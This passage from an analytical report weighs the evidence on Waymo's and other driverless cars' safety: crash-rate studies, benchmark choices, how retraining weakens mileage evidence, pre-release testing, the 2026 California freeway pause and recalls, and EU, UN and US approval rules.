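The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged 78% too minor to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles on surface streets from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported. Its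 rate of such crashes was 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

They also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate just includes no difference. This second result is some reassurance about needless braking, but it doesn't prove that such braking is rare.

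The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS expect 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive, while the IIHS benchmark covers police-reported crashes across the wider urban area. The two studies also count Waymo's injury crashes differently, so comparing one study's crash count with the other's benchmark would be invalid. Both studies find a large reduction when they apply their own method to Waymo and human drivers alike, and that agreement is better evidence than either percentage alone.

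Another problem is that driverless cars are often empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared reportable crashes across all US operators with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, their figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer for crash rates, but the injury figures are still biased.

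Jang also gives a reason for caution about any study that relies on operators' own written crash reports, including the IIHS one. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model reading the operators' descriptions recognised this in only seven. Human readers may do better, and Teoh and colleagues found that police involvement rose steadily with their own ratings.

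Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the average human driver doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. People also crash more often in older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and still 90% lower than for the latest models. Professional drivers might be a tougher comparison. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller (2026) rejects this claim in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare it with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

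### What the record shows about architecture

The record is strong evidence that a hybrid can work. Waymo's cars combine jointly trained models with readable outputs, a separate validation layer, several kinds of sensor and detailed maps. They crash much less often than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. But every part was present on every mile, so we can't tell from the record which parts were necessary.

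Waymo's mileage record may cover more than one architecture. About 170 million of the miles were driven before 2026, and Waymo described its current foundation model only in December 2025, so much of the record could come from older versions with more separate models.

Tesla and the other end-to-end developers have no public record comparable to Waymo's, so nobody can make the most useful comparison, which is between their crash rates and Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported results for Waymo alone because it was the only company whose published mileage could be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and staff who could step in remotely. Nebot and Berrio Perez call its early performance strong, but outsiders need crash counts and mileage from the same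 cars to check that. Wayve's supervised service in London is only a few months old.

Tesla's supervised system has driven far more miles, but the driver is responsible and corrects its mistakes. A low crash rate could mean that the network drives well or that drivers reliably catch its errors. To separate these effects, Tesla would have to publish how often drivers intervene and estimate what would have happened if they hadn't.

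A modular design doesn't guarantee safety either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system built from conventional modules. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Testing the whole system exposed these problems quickly because a bad car fails often. Enormous mileages are needed to show that a good car is safe enough.

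### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

The calculations so far assume that the car stays the same while it accumulates mileage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. *Certified Control* (2021) concludes that any change to the code invalidates the mileage evidence.

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, if every car ran the same unchanged software, one version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles and about four months to cover the 69 million miles from the Bayesian example. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, thinks updates may come weekly. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update could invalidate previous experience, as could each change in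 the roads and traffic around the car.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases and defends this as normal practice. Researchers also combine several manufacturers' systems when they study whether automatic emergency braking works. Combining releases is a sound way to measure how Waymo's service has affected crashes so far, but it can't show that a new release is safe. Waymo agrees that this is a different question, and it tests each candidate against acceptance criteria before release.

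An average over many versions can also hide a bad one. Suppose one version had five times the usual rate of injury crashes and drove for a week before Waymo withdrew it. It would have about 13 such crashes instead of 3, which would raise the total in the table from 183 to about 194 and leave the overall reduction at 81%.

A company can monitor each new version through its fleet's crash record, but this is slow. To have about an 80% chance of noticing that a crash rate has doubled, the company must drive far enough to expect about nine crashes at the old rate. Waymo would cover that distance in three or four weeks for injury crashes, but for crashes with serious injuries it would need about 800 million miles, which would take nearly four years.

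Pooled miles do provide evidence about the company's process for deciding when to release. If many releases in a row have driven safely, that process probably works, which is a reason to trust the next release. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the next release is to earlier ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers models that predict reliability from the trend across versions, but warns that a trend can reverse, so each version still needs some road testing. For learned components, it doubts that data from earlier versions can support a reliability claim about a new one at all, because engineers can't explain what changed.

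### Testing a new version before release

Engineers usually start with regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could. The taxi's team would keep a library of recorded and simulated encounters, run both versions on it and inspect every encounter where they behave differently, even if their average scores match.

The library becomes a weaker test as the team uses it. When a new version fails a scene, the team naturally adds similar scenes to the training data. The next version will probably pass, but it may have learned little beyond those examples. The team therefore needs a second set of scenes that the developers never see, and has to keep adding to it.

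Testers also need to know what the library leaves out. They can list combinations of weather, lighting, road layout and pedestrian behaviour and count the scenes for each. These counts measure coverage of only the listed combinations, and real streets can present others. Liu and colleagues found previously unknown unsafe scenarios for Autoware.Universe, so some testing has to search for failures outside the list.

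Simulation makes it practical to test large numbers of encounters because it can skip the empty road between them. If each encounter lasts 20 seconds, 30 million take about 170,000 simulated hours instead of 300 million hours of driving. But to support the taxi's limit, the scenes would have to be independent and occur in realistic proportions, and the simulator would have to reproduce whatever makes the car fail. If it left out low sun and spray, 30 million encounters without a failure would give no information about the failures those conditions cause.

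Simulated crashes can support more modest claims. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its automated driver in place of each vehicle's driver in turn. The automated driver avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The crashes came from human driving, so the test couldn't reveal dangers that only an automated driver creates.

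A company can then run the new version in shadow mode, in which it receives live or recorded data from the fleet and proposes trajectories without controlling the car. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers can rank these proposals for safety and comfort before release. Shadow mode tests the new version on data from real streets at little risk, but it is still an open-loop test.

Finally, the company can release the version in stages, first to test drivers and then to a small part of the fleet. If 1% of a fleet like Waymo's drives the new version for a week, it covers about 40,000 miles. If no injury crashes occur in that distance, the team can conclude only that the injury crash rate is below about 75 per million miles, which is 20 times Waymo's human benchmark. The early stages can catch gross faults. To detect subtler ones, the team has to track more common events, such as hard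 braking and near misses, and show that they predict crashes.

### Which evidence survives

A modular car must still go through these stages after retraining, but its team can keep more of the earlier results. The table compares retraining the taxi's single network with retraining only the camera detector in the modular version.

| Evidence | Single network retrained | Camera detector retrained |
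|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratings and safety goals | Still valid | Still valid |
| Tests of the brakes | Still valid | Still valid |
| Library of test scenes | Reusable, but the team must run it again | Reusable, but the team must run it again |
| Planner tests on artificial object lists | Never existed | Still valid |
| Camera detector's error rate | Never existed | The team must measure it again |
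| Miles driven by the whole car | From an older version | From an older version |

After retraining, about 30,000 encounters without a miss would support the camera channel's limit of one miss in 10,000, while the single network needs 30 million. The modular team can also use recordings for most of this work, because whether a detector finds a pedestrian in an image doesn't depend on what the car does next. A network that drives needs closed-loop tests, in which its actions change the images it receives.

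The factor of 1,000 is still valid only if the camera and lidar fail independently. The team would have to check that again, along with how well the planner handles the new detector's errors. A jointly trained system keeps the advantage only for parts that the company freezes.

### The freeway pause

In November 2026 Waymo faced a fault that hadn't shown up in its crash record. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get past a highway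 patrol car that was holding back traffic.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also issued two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

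Waymo said that the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries, so it couldn't have appeared in crash statistics. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways. The regulator acted on what the cars did, without waiting for an injury. Koopman had similarly argued a year earlier that negligent driving and risks concentrated in particular places matter even when the overall crash rate is low.

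Waymo's architecture lets its engineers look for the cause in several places. They can check whether the encoder listed the cones and barriers, whether the decoder's map showed the lane as closed, and what trajectory the decoder proposed. They can also check why the validation layer, which is supposed to enforce traffic laws, apparently accepted that trajectory. The repair depends on what they find. If the cones were missing from the list, more labelled examples might help, but if the map showed the closure and the car drove in anyway, better detection wouldn't help. Waymo hasn't said publicly which of these happened.

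With a monolithic network, engineers could learn what the network responds to by adding cones or a flashing arrow to the recorded scene until the car turned away. This would help them choose new training data, but it wouldn't give them a separate part to repair.

Waymo's earlier recall suggests that finding the cause of a fault is not enough. In June, the company had recalled its cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The November fault may have had a different cause, but a team that tests a repair only on the reported kind of closure could easily miss a related one.

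Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closed lanes it meets. To show that a repair has reduced this to one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 closures without a mistake. The closures should include kinds that the developers didn't use in training, with cones, barrels, parked trucks and police cars, by day and at night. The team must also show that the car hasn't started stopping for cones beside an open lane, since an unnecessary stop on a freeway can kill. In late November Waymo was still developing its freeway repair. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to continue testing with trained specialists in the cars.

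Meanwhile, pausing freeway driving controls the hazard, whatever its cause. Removing freeways from the operational design domain works for any architecture, and the company can do it before anyone understands the fault. Intersections where police are directing traffic are harder to exclude, because police can appear at any of them.

### What approval bodies require

The main approval rules for automated driving mostly concern the finished vehicle's behaviour and the company's safety process, and none prescribes an architecture. Component standards such as ISO 26262 still shape how companies develop the electronics and software.

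EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that it handles systems nobody can fully inspect in three ways. It limits where they may operate, tests the whole system's behaviour in set scenarios rather than how particular components work, and continues to monitor vehicles after they reach the market. A monolithic network could in principle pass. Eriksson objects that approval never resolves the uncertainty, so the public become subjects in an experiment that continues on the road. The mileage calculations suggest that some of this is unavoidable, since no affordable test before release can measure very rare failures. Eriksson's objection is still a reason to insist on small first stages and full reporting.

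The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to end-to-end driving because it puts strict duties on AI that serves as a safety component. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* summarises research by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who point out that automated vehicles blur the line between operating components and safety components. That line is especially hard to draw when a single network does the driving.

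United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply, work in a similar way to the EU's. Regulation 157 sets out what a car must do during automated lane keeping, such as how it responds when another vehicle cuts in. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance in which the person remains responsible. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage and record software changes, and to go back to the approval authority if a change affects something the authority approved. The difficult part is deciding whether retraining a driving network has affected something the authority approved.

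The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system in 2026. EU law lets one country provisionally approve technology that existing rules don't cover, after which a committee of member states can extend the approval to the whole Union. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to this route in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). It complained that an unelected committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on a single national approval. This objection is about who examined the evidence and how openly, and it would apply equally to a modular system. The approval is also weak support for driverless use, because the safety argument for a supervised system can rely on the driver.

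The US has no comparable federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. States decide who may operate driverless cars. California requires permits and can restrict them, as it did with Waymo, while Arizona and Texas are more permissive. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so regulators may not know how far a fleet has driven. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage reports for each location, with driverless and supervised operation listed separately, which would let anyone calculate Tesla's missing crash rates.

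UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, comes closest to dealing with the taxi's problem directly. Koopman was its lead author. The standard calls for a safety case covering the whole product, including its machine learning, with an independent assessment. It sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. A company with a monolithic network may use any argument it can support, but must keep that argument up to date as the network changes.
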